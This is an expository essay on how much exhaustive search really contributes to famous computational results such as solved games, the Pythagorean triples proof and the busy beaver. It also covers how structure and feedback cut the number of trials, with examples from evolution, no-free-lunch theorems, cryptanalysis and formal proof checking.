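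One program then split the problem into a million cases. It looked for numbers whose placement would force the most others, and stopped splitting a case once the rest looked manageable. The cases needed between 12 and 49 choices each. The program split these again into billions of smaller cases and passed them to a second program. Whenever the second program reached a contradiction, it worked out the cause and added a rule to avoid the same mistake elsewhere. Splitting the problem took 21,900 hours of processor time, more than the 13,200 hours needed to solve the pieces.

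People also adjusted the splitting rule by hand. Tuning three constants cut the estimated total from 300,000 core-hours with the standard settings to 35,000. This saved a lot of electricity, but the project would probably have succeeded without it, since 800 cores could have completed the longer computation in 16 days.

The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker. The checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases left nothing out, and about 2,600 days of processor time to confirm that each was impossible.

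The computation also produced a short explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid division of the smaller numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group. But it took a computer to establish that those four numbers are always divided this way.

### Splitting and symmetry in 2026

Recent results suggest that the success of an exhaustive search can depend heavily on splitting the problem into pieces. The no-three-in-line problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid without putting three on a straight line. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) establishes that this number is 40 for a 5 × 5 × 5 grid. A standard solver worked on the whole problem for 10,000 seconds without finishing. When the problem was split into 256 pieces, the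 same solver finished every piece, the last in 2,785 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because it sets the time for single pieces against the time for the whole problem.

People still design some of these splits. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that majority votes among five voters cannot produce certain patterns of wins between pairs of candidates. Its 3,414,729 cases come from a mathematical analysis of the problem, whereas the Pythagorean computation used a general splitting rule. A separate proof shows that the cases cover every possibility.

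Handling symmetry is becoming easier to automate. In 2017 Heule and Kullmann wrote that their methods worked poorly on highly symmetric problems, such as those about networks in which every point can swap places with every other. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) used a solver called SMS, which recognizes many relabelled copies of the same network and skips them. SMS can output a relabelling to justify each rule that excludes copies, so another program can check that the search hasn't missed anything.

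### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and produced a program that can never lose. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) put the main search at about 10^14 positions, and IEEE Spectrum reported the same figure. The university's press release, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), wrongly said the team had sifted through all 500 billion billion positions.

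The search could skip so many positions because a proof that Black can avoid losing has to consider every move White might make, but only one adequate reply to each. Alpha-beta pruning, which Deep Blue also used, exploits this. If each position offers *b* moves, a search *d* moves deep involves about b^d positions, but with perfect pruning it needs only about b^(d/2). That halves the size of the search in bits, as Grover's algorithm does, but on an ordinary computer.

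Perfect pruning requires the program to try the best move first, so it needs a way to estimate which moves are good. The Alberta team used evaluations from their own checkers program, Chinook, and started the search along a line of play that human experts considered best. They also chose which openings to analyse. Of the roughly 300 possible sequences for the first three moves, over 100 duplicate others and alpha-beta pruning made most of the rest irrelevant, so the proof needed only 19. Even so, much of the work was unnecessary. The programs ran about 15 million searches, while the smallest proof tree the team could extract afterwards had 3.3 million positions.

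The team also worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. This added another 3.9 × 10^13 positions and let the main search stop once only ten pieces were left. Neither method would have been practical alone. A table of every position would have needed about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, and a forward search without a table would have had to examine about 10^21 positions on optimistic assumptions.

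The project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of several years because the computers were too slow. The table for eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time, but in 2001 the team recomputed it in a month.

Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it too is a draw by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 of them. At the program's reported speed, that search would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core roughly 1,300 years.

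Takizawa's search relied on educated guesses. An existing Othello program, Edax, spent ten seconds assessing each of the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of these positions and predicted a result for each, so that the whole game had to be a draw if every prediction was right. Where several choices looked equally good, Takizawa favoured positions that were common in a database of 61,549 human games. The computers then proved all 2,587 predictions. A wrong prediction would have made the search take longer, but could not have led to a wrong answer. The search could not skip positions that looked clearly won, and much of the computing went into confirming that they were.

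These proofs show how to avoid losing from the start of the game, but not the best move in every position. Making a table that covers every position is a bigger task, and researchers had believed it infeasible for Connect Four. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents such a table, which takes up 89.6 gigabytes. Böck's program works on whole sets of positions at once, using compact diagrams that describe what the positions in a set have in common, so a search can cover every position without visiting them one at a time.

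### Chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but complete tables exist for positions with few pieces. A program builds them by working backwards from checkmate, as in Shannon's procedure for the whole game. It marks positions as won, or as lost if every move gives the opponent a win, until it finds no more of either. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture or promotion moves the game from one table to another, so the tables have to be built in a certain order. The seven-piece tables depend on the six-piece results. The table for an ending with one pawn depends on the results for the endings in which that pawn has become a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

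The largest complete set of chess endgame tablebases covers every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* gives the total as 423,836,835,667,331 positions, and the free Syzygy version took about five months to generate. According to ChessBase, the first publicly accessible seven-piece set took up about 140 terabytes in 2012, while the free one needs a little over 18, or about a third of a bit per position.

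Chess endgame tables are the closest of the famous results to blind enumeration. People worked out the order of the search and how to compress the tables, but the program still had to go through every position, so the tables grow quickly as pieces are added. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven, so the eighth piece adds about 6.5 bits to the size of the search.

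Part of the eight-piece set is nevertheless available, and its makers chose carefully what to include. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far end without a capture, so any move that isn't a capture leads to another position of the same kind, and any capture leads to a position in the seven-piece tables. Positions with such a pair of pawns make up only 1.3% of the eight-piece total, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach.

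In 2026 Ronald de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can in principle generate the full set of 8-piece tables on ordinary hardware. He estimated that the largest tables without pawns would take about 12.5 days each and the largest with one pawn about a month. The 2,520 tables would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. De Man doesn't expect anyone to complete them before the end of 2030, and thinks the hardest part may be finding someone to host them.

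### The fifth busy beaver

Like the other searches, the *busy beaver* problem has a finite number of candidates, but testing one of them may never end. The candidates are simple Turing machines, each with a single endless tape and a table of instructions. Some eventually halt and others run forever. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that any machine of a given size can take before halting, when it starts on a blank tape.

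A Turing machine with five states and two symbols has ten entries in its table. Each entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 (about 16.7 trillion) machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof completed in 2024 that the longest run among the machines that halt is 47,176,870 steps.

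The proof reduces the number of machines to check by filling in each table only as needed. It starts with a blank table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then makes one new machine for each useful way of filling it. If the first instruction makes the machine move right and stay in the same state, the machine will repeat that instruction forever. The other nine entries then don't matter, so this one case covers 21^9 machines, or about 794 billion. The proof also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine, about one in 92,000.

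Running the machines was enough to find the answer, but not to prove it. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine with a similar enumeration that took about ten days. When the project behind the proof ran the machines for 47,176,870 steps in 2022, more than 88 million were still running, and any of them might have halted later and set a new record.

Hundreds of people joined the effort to rule this out, many of them programmers and students with no academic post. They wrote *deciders*, which are programs that try to prove a machine will never halt. Each decider detects a particular kind of endless behaviour (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Short runs and a decider that detects loops settled about 97% of the machines. A second decider handled another six million, which left 6,837 for other methods.

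The last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, and the formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Finding the arguments for the entire proof took two years, but a computer can now run it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, so computing power was hardly the obstacle.

### How much was brute force

Heule and Kullmann argue for computing power by pointing to problems it has settled. In 2017 they knew of no ordinary mathematical proof for any version of the Pythagorean triples problem, only computational ones. They suspect that some short mathematical statements have only enormous proofs, in which case waiting for a clever argument would be pointless. Schaeffer's team described their checkers program as relying almost completely on search, with little need for knowledge of the game.

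The other view is that people and programs narrowed the problems so much that the enumeration was the easy part. Comparing the raw spaces with the cases examined gives some support to both sides:

| Search | Raw space | Cases examined | Bits saved | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece chess tables | 4.2 × 10^14 positions | All | 0 | About five months |
| Fifth busy beaver | 1.7 × 10^13 machines | 1.8 × 10^8 | 16 of 44 | 45 minutes on 13 cores |
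| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | 1.4 × 10^14 | 22 of 69 | 1989 to 2007, with a break |
| Othello | 10^28 positions | 1.5 × 10^18 | 33 of 93 | About 1,300 core-years |
| Pythagorean triples | 2^7825 divisions | Billions | About 7,790 of 7,825 | 35,000 core-hours |

For the two games and the busy beaver, the reductions account for at most a little over a third of the bits, and enumeration accounts for the rest. The reductions were still indispensable, because without them checkers would have needed more than three million times as much computing.

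Enumeration contributed almost nothing to the Pythagorean triples result. Counting only the billions of cases may slightly understate its contribution, since each case took many steps to settle. But 35,000 hours on a processor that does three billion operations per second comes to about 4 × 10^17 operations. Even if every operation had tested a different division of the numbers into two sets, the search would have covered only about 2^58 of the 2^7,825 possible divisions.

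The figures also depend on how one describes the raw space. The reductions saved 132 bits when measured against Othello's total of about 10^58 possible games. Treating two games that reach the same position as one case is also a reduction, but people tend to forget to count it because it's so familiar.

Human insight accounts for only part of the reduction in the Pythagorean computation. Tuning the constants by hand saved a factor of about nine, or roughly three bits, and the initial simplifications, which people also chose, removed about 4,080 bits. The remaining 3,700 or so came from software that automatically identified cases it could skip. The same kind of software checks computer chips for faults, and its only inputs specific to this problem were the list of triples and a good rule for splitting. Heule and Kullmann are therefore right that a computer settled the question where human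 insight had not, but it did so almost entirely by reasoning about the cases rather than trying them.

With unlimited time, most of these reductions would be unnecessary. An unbounded search could reach the same answers by trying all 2^7825 divisions or following every game of checkers to its end. The busy beaver problem is different, because running a machine for longer never shows that it will run forever. To replace the people who proved that particular machines never halt, an unbounded search would have to look for proofs.

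## How structure and feedback replace trials

A thief who can feel each wheel of a lock catch still has to find the one right combination, but can check it one digit at a time. For targets with more parts, this saves an enormous number of trials.

### Checking a target in parts

Suppose a target of *b* bits has *k* independent parts of equal size, and the searcher can test each part separately. Each part is then a target of *b/k* bits, which takes about 2^(b/k) random trials on average. The searcher keeps a part once it is right and goes on to the next, so the costs of the parts add up instead of multiplying:

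trials ≈ k × 2^(b/k)

For a 100-bit target, the formula gives these figures:

| Number of parts | Bits in each part | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.2 million |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 5 | 640 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 |

The searcher learns more from each failure when the parts are small. A failure in a blind search for the whole target eliminates one of 10^30 candidates. A failed guess at a ten-bit part eliminates one of its 1,024 settings, and therefore every candidate with that setting, about a thousandth of the whole space.

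The formula depends on strong conditions. The right setting for one part must not depend on the others, and the searcher must be able to keep what it has already found. The search also takes at least as many trials as its largest indivisible part requires. If 50 of the 100 bits form a single block, that block takes about 10^15 trials, however finely the rest can be divided.

A physically bounded search badly needs structure and feedback, whereas an unbounded one can do without them because it can complete any finite number of trials, even 10^30. Riedinger's 830-bit key is the largest that a cosmic quantum computer could find. If someone could test it in 83 separate parts of 10 bits each, about 85,000 trials would be enough, which a person could do by hand.

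### Selecting people and training them

The same arithmetic applies to hiring. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) compares two ways to get a collaborator who is good at many things. An employer can select, by testing people until one has all the skills, or train someone who lacks some of them.

Requiring a job candidate to be above the median in mathematics is one bit of selection, since half of all people pass. Requiring above-median writing as well makes it two bits, and about one person in four passes (slightly more in practice, because the two skills tend to be correlated). With *k* bits of requirements, an employer has to test about 2^k people to find one who passes. Wentworth rounds the world's population up to ten billion, so testing everyone provides about 33.2 bits of selection.

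Being in the top 1/32 for a skill is a five-bit requirement. If the skills were independent, testing all ten billion people would find only about nine who met that standard in six skills, and probably nobody who met it in seven.

Teaching someone two unrelated skills, by contrast, takes as long as teaching the first plus teaching the second, so a seventh skill takes about as long as the sixth did. The teacher in effect works on the target one part at a time.

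Wentworth grants that schools and companies mostly select people rather than train them. He suggests that this is because systematic training requires a test to show whether it is working, and an employer who has such a test can use it to select instead, which takes fewer resources when only a few bits are needed. A reader of the essay proposed selecting for the one quality that nobody knows how to teach and training the rest. This fits the formula if the unteachable quality is treated as a block that nobody can divide.

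### The weasel program

The best-known demonstration of step-by-step search is a short program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Its target is a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40, so the line is a 133-bit target for random typing.

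Dawkins's program starts with a random string and makes copies of it with occasional errors. It keeps whichever copy most resembles a target phrase and repeats the process from that copy. On its first run, it reached the phrase in 43 generations, which took about half an hour. Dawkins estimated that random typing on the same computer would take about 10^30 years. Rewriting the program in a faster language cut the time to 11 seconds, a reduction of about seven bits, compared with well over a hundred from changing the method of search.

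Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes a version without copies. The phrase, without its spaces, is the combination of a lock with 23 lettered wheels, and someone spins the wheels once per second. If all 23 must show the correct letter in the same spin, the average wait is about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the correct letter, the average wait is about a minute and a half.

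The second figure assumes that the wheels can be set correctly in any order, which real problems often don't allow. Arthur compares this with turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. It takes four steps if any string of letters will do, but more if every intermediate string has to be an English word, and for some pairs of words there is no route. In Arthur's worst solvable case, only one order is permitted, so each wheel must be set correctly before the next can count. The lock then takes just under ten minutes, still far less than 10^25 years.

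Adding more searchers helps much less than keeping the correct letters. A billion blind trials are enough to find a target string of about six letters. If a billion people each made that many trials, they could expect to find one of about twelve.

But the search has to keep the correct letters it finds. In Arthur's model, correct letters can also change by accident. If this happens too often, the search loses progress as fast as it makes it and becomes effectively random.

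### Where the information comes from

One objection to the weasel program is that it already contains its target phrase. Dawkins himself called the model misleading in this respect, since evolution has no distant goal and favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce now.

But the monkey's search contains the phrase too, because something has to recognize it when the monkey types it. The searches differ in how much information their tests provide. A failed pass-or-fail test provides almost none, while a score for the number of correct characters, from 0 to 28, can provide up to 4.9 bits per trial. At that rate, even a perfect reasoner would need at least 28 trials to be sure of identifying a random 28-character string.

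Feedback can also be useful without coming from someone who knows the answer and wants to help. The cheap lock reveals its combination because its parts fit loosely. But the objection is right that the information has to come from somewhere, and there are theorems about how much a searcher can do without it.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems. On that average, a careful method does no better than picking candidates at random.

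Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher opens the first box and finds a prize. Four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each contain a prize in two of them, so the discovery doesn't help the searcher choose the next box. The same is true after any sequence of discoveries and for any number of boxes. Similarly, on average over every possible landscape, a climber looking for the highest point does as well walking downhill as uphill.

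Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, adds a limit on how many problems can suit one method. Let *p* be the chance that a random pick hits the target, and *q* the chance per trial that some algorithm achieves. The fraction of problems on which the algorithm does at least that well is at most

p/q

If the target is one candidate in a million, an algorithm can have a 10% chance of finding it per trial on at most one problem in 100,000. More generally, an algorithm can gain *b* bits over blind search on at most one problem in 2^b.

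For any given feedback, an algorithm's chances of picking each candidate must add up to 100%. It can give a 10% chance to at most ten candidates, whether the space holds a thousand or 10^40, so it does badly when the target is not among them.

Both results depend on which problems they include. The no-free-lunch theorems hold only for a set of problems that stays the same however one reshuffles the scores among the candidates. Montañez drops that condition but pairs every possible target with every possible source of feedback, including irrelevant and misleading ones, so the feedback usually has nothing to do with the target.

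Montañez says that the limit holds whatever mixture of problems the real world supplies. This is true of the count, but a kind of problem that is rare on a list of all possible problems may still be the kind that people usually meet. Montañez accepts as much elsewhere in the paper, and gives a second formula for cases where the feedback is informative:

chance of success per trial ≤ (I + D + 1) / b

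Here *I* is the number of bits of information the feedback carries about the target, *D* measures how predictable the target was beforehand, and *b* is the size of the target in bits. If a 100-bit target could be anywhere and the feedback carries nine bits about it, no algorithm can have more than a 10% chance of hitting it per trial.

There is good reason to think that real problems are unusual. Most possible yes-or-no tests on 300-bit candidates follow no pattern, so writing one down means listing its answer for every candidate, and all the matter and radiation in Lloyd's universe could not store that list. Any test that someone can run on candidates of that length must follow a far shorter rule, which makes it a very rare exception. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where the no-free-lunch theorems describe a maximally disordered universe where thinking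 would be useless.

A short rule doesn't guarantee that a search can be guided. The rules of SHA-256 fit on a page or two, yet Bitcoin miners have to rely on trial and error.

### The argument from intelligent design

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, has used these theorems to argue that evolution needs help from an intelligence. In his book *No Free Lunch*, he argued that evolution can't search better than chance. Dembski and Marks (2009) argue more carefully in *Conservation of Information in Search* that even a moderately large search will fail without specific information about the target or the search space. They call the number of bits that such information saves the *active information* of the search.

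Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, had already taken the argument a step further. If blind search is hopeless, success requires a better search method, but someone or something has to find that method among all the possible ones. Dembski argued that this "search for a search" is no easier than the original search. He was still making the argument in January 2026, in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, an episode of the intelligent-design podcast ID the Future.

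Some critics dismissed the mathematics itself. Shallit (2002), reviewing *No Free Lunch* for a biology journal, called it "pseudomathematics". A more useful reply is to accept the measure and identify where the information is. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) applies the measure to the weasel program. Blind typing needs about 10^40 tries and one version of the program needs about 728, so the active information is about 124 bits. In biology, the corresponding information lies in how fitness changes between neighbouring genetic sequences. Natural selection transfers this information from the environment into the genes rather than creating it.

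Both sides therefore agree that a successful search draws on information that was already there, but they disagree about whether a landscape that evolution can climb needs a special explanation. It would need one if it had been drawn at random from all possible landscapes, since nearly all of those are patternless, but there is no reason to suppose that it was. Changing one amino acid in a protein leaves hundreds of others where they were, so we would expect many of the protein's neighbours to behave much as it does. Wilke (2014) makes this the main answer to Dembski in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, arguing that evolution works on biological landscapes, which tend to be smooth enough to climb.

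### How evolution finds proteins

Evolution falls between blind search and deliberate engineering. Mutations are blind, but selection keeps the ones that help. How much selection reduces the number of trials needed depends on how the working sequences are arranged among all possible sequences.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, give the most favourable case. They imagine a species that needs a better version of each of 20,000 genes, each with a one-in-40 chance of improving per round. Waiting for all the genes to improve in the same round would take about 40^20,000 rounds, or 10^32,041. (The paper prints 10^34,040, which seems to be a slip.) If the species keeps each improvement, the number of genes still to improve falls by a fortieth per round, and about 390 rounds are enough. This assumes that every improvement helps regardless of the other genes, which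 is the independence condition again.

A new protein may not come in such convenient parts, so biologists have tried to measure how common working proteins are, with very different results. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for ones that bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 does, which makes ATP binding a 37-bit target. In 2004 Douglas Axe altered groups of amino acids in a weakened bacterial enzyme and estimated that as few as one sequence in 10^77 might perform a given enzyme's function, which would make it a 256-bit target.

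The two experiments measured different things. Binding a common molecule is much easier than catalyzing a reaction, and an enzyme that barely works tolerates fewer changes than one that works well. Still, the gap between the results matters for blind search. If bacteria had divided every 20 to 30 minutes for 3.5 billion years, there would have been nearly 10^14 generations. With about 10^30 bacteria alive at a time, that makes at most 10^44 cell divisions. Even if every division had tested a completely new protein, the search would have covered only about 146 bits, which is far more than Keefe and Szostak's target requires but far too few for Axe's.

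Neither estimate shows how far one working protein is from the next, which matters more for a step-by-step search. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies a case where selection gives no guidance until a genetic sequence is close to the target. The target is a broad peak, made up of every sequence that matches an ideal one in enough places. Outside the peak all sequences are equally fit, so the sequence changes by random drift.

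DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the ideal one at about three-quarters of its positions. If the peak is wide enough to include sequences that far from the ideal, drift finds it in a time that grows polynomially with the sequence's length, but if the peak is any narrower, the expected time grows exponentially.

Starting nearby doesn't change this. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters has only ten wrong. A random mutation spoils one of the 990 correct letters 99% of the time and corrects a wrong one only once in 300 times. The sequence therefore tends to drift away from the ideal one until about 750 letters are wrong, when gains and losses balance. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that neither running many searches in parallel nor scattering many peaks at random solves the problem.

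They then proposed a solution they call *regeneration*. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy is free to mutate. If the original gene is only a few mutations away from the target, repeated duplication gives evolution a steady supply of new starting points near it. For a copy of 1,000 letters with two wrong, the chance that its first two mutations are exactly the right ones is about one in 4.5 million. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it, but with millions of copies, one will probably succeed. The number of copies needed grows as a power of the gene's length, so the search takes polynomial time.

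Wilke argues that the exponential result follows from surrounding the peaks with flat ground, and that regeneration relies on the target being nearby. He considers the whole argument close to a tautology, in which evolution succeeds wherever the landscape allows it to. He also points to evidence that real landscapes often allow this. In laboratory populations and computer simulations, complex new functions have appeared within a few thousand generations. By one estimate, 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

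Wilke is probably right about the biology, but the mathematics still shows that being close to a target helps little unless the searcher can tell that it is close or can keep returning to the same starting point. Wilke leaves open how close different high-fitness organisms are to each other genetically, and more computing power can't answer that without measurements of real sequences.

### Understanding the rule

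Evolution can use only the feedback its environment supplies, but a person can sometimes read the rule behind the test. The example of a ten-million-digit string in which every digit matches its neighbours, from the exchange about Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, shows how much knowing the rule helps.

If the test reports only whether the whole string passes, a blind search needs about 2^9,999,999 trials. If it also reports which neighbouring digits differ, the target splits into 9,999,999 parts of one bit each, and the formula gives about 20 million trials. A person who understands the rule writes ten million zeros and needs one trial. A narrower target can be easier to hit than a wider one once someone sees its structure. The song was a wider target, but knowing that the listener wants something pleasant isn't enough to work out which digits to write.

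*Measuring Optimization Power* points out that people tend to count the work of finding such a rule only once, however often they use it. Deep Blue's programmers had to find a good way of playing chess only once, while the machine had to search again in every game.

A recent example of the same saving in trials comes from codebreaking. HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a way to check who wrote a message, designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker needs the secret key to forge signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack after experts had examined the scheme for two years as a candidate for a US standard.

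HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but didn't know whether anyone could find one. The model found one after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. Two copies of the model considered the key idea. One dismissed it too early, while the other worked out how to use it.

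The symmetry removes about half the bits from the search for a key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, describes it as a more thorough use of well-known tools. The attack is still an exponential search, so doubling the size of the keys would restore the original security. But larger keys would have spoiled HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

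Mythos Preview made less progress on AES, the most widely used cipher. It attacked a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and found a way to avoid guessing one 8-bit value. Counting other added and saved work, the attack became 200 to 800 times faster, but it still takes about 2^89 operations. A scheme like HAWK needs a tidy mathematical structure to work, which gives an attacker more to exploit than a deliberately messy cipher like AES does.

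### Avoiding the worst case

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that complexity theory usually concerns exact solutions to the worst possible case, which people rarely need. This is a reply to writers who argue that exponential growth in the computation that problems require will limit any intelligence, however capable. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, argues in the case of AI that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so a mind with far more computing power than ours could solve only slightly bigger problems.

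His main example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. All known methods that guarantee the exact answer can take exponential time. Even so, researchers have exactly solved a case with 85,900 cities, which has more than 10^386,000 possible tours. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference too small to matter much to a delivery company.

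Gwern also argues that a small advantage can matter a great deal. He compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with the best chess program of 2016. Both face the same exponentially growing tree of moves, and neither can search more than a tiny part of it. Yet based on their ratings, the program would score about 94% in single games, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

This is a good reply to Naam, but approximation helps only when a near miss is worth something. A tour that is slightly too long still visits every city, but a 128-bit key with one wrong bit is useless. For problems like that, Gwern's better point is that a capable agent can change the problem. The documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency often got round strong encryption without any mathematical breakthrough, by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping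 the cables between data centres and stealing keys. A search through all 2^128 keys could not find any of these methods, because it only tests keys.

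## Who supplies the test

In 2020 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong imagined finding a laptop on the doorstep with a note from God. The laptop runs any program at any finite speed its owner chooses and displays the output after one minute. At 10^1,000 steps per second, it could complete a search of about 3,300 bits, four times as many bits as the largest search Riedinger's cosmic quantum computer could manage. The contributor had meant to continue the story but could think of surprisingly little that the machine would make possible, and asked readers for ideas.

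They had plenty. The ideas look alike until one asks how the laptop would know that it had succeeded:

| Proposed use | How the laptop recognizes success | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mining bitcoin | The hash falls below the threshold | Nothing new |
| Breaking ciphers | The decrypted message makes sense | Enough encrypted text |
| Proving theorems | A proof checker accepts the text | A formal statement of the theorem |
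| Playing Go perfectly | The rules say who won | The rules |
| Curing cancer | A simulated patient recovers | A model of the body and a definition of recovery |
| Building tiny machines | A simulated machine works | A model of the physics and a specification |

Another reader suggested generating every program up to 100 megabytes and keeping the shortest and fastest one that passes a set of test cases, but someone still has to write the cases.

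In codebreaking, the test can fail even when the search is complete. Suppose someone has encrypted an English message with a 128-bit key, and the laptop tries every key. Only one is right, but some wrong keys will happen to turn a short message into different, plausible English. Each letter of English carries about 3.2 bits less information than a random letter, so each extra letter cuts the number of plausible wrong keys by a factor of about nine. A 20-letter message leaves about 2^64 plausible wrong keys. By about 40 letters, the right key is probably the only one left, as Shannon worked out in a 1949 paper on secrecy.

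A *one-time pad* uses a random key as long as the message. Trying every key therefore produces every possible message of that length, including "attack at dawn" and "attack at noon", and nothing in the results would show the laptop's owner which message was sent.

### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One reader proposed checking every text shorter than about 100 terabytes to see whether it proved the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with an AI model proved the hypothesis in November 2026. It dates from 1859 and states that all the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

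A brute-force search on the Riemann hypothesis could go through the zeros or through possible proofs. By 2021, David Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed that about the first 12 trillion zeros are on the critical line, but checking a finite number of zeros can't prove the hypothesis. A proof is a finite text, so a search through texts in order of length will eventually reach one if it exists.

The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, worked with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The lines would have to average almost six million characters for the proof to exceed 100 terabytes, so the reader's search would have found this proof or a shorter one. The speed typed into the laptop would have been a number about 240 trillion digits long.

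Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis without enumerating anything. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right setting to transfer them to. Claude then took over much of the work and supplied steps that astonished him.

The check also took a lot of preparation. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things. First, the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Second, the code compiles, as dozens of people reported. Third, the code proves that particular statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent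 tools to compare it with the one the code proves. Fourth, the proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

The volunteers also ran these last checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained code that could interfere with the checker. That precaution would matter much more in a brute-force search than with an honest mathematician, because a search in order of length returns the shortest text that passes. If a bug let the checker accept a bogus proof a few hundred lines long, the laptop would find it long before it reached a proof of 17 million lines. It would also find any text that exploits a loosely worded statement.

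### Searching in a model and in the world

No checker like Lean exists for a cure or a new machine. The owner can try candidates in the world, or build a model of the world and try them in the model. Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, illustrates the difference with the task of searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight.

One way to search a pile of rocks is to use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far. Another is to weigh every rock on a scale, type the weights into a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. Both searches can follow the same steps, but after the spreadsheet search someone still has to go back to the pile and find the right rock.

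Wentworth calls the model a capital investment. Once built, the spreadsheet can be used to answer other questions, such as which rocks together weigh ten kilograms, without lifting a rock again. But it adds sources of error. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a weight, or the rocks may get mixed up afterwards. The balance method depends only on the balance working. A commenter added that a table of weights is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock, so whoever builds the model has to guess which facts will matter.

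Unlimited computing removes the limit on trials in a model, but trials in the world still take time. If all eight billion people ran one experiment a day for a century, they would complete about 3 × 10^14 trials, enough for a 48-bit target. A common estimate of the number of small molecules that might work as drugs is 10^60, or 199 bits. Some trials also can't be undone. A wrong drug can kill the patient, and nobody can compare policies for preventing nuclear war by seeing how often each one fails.

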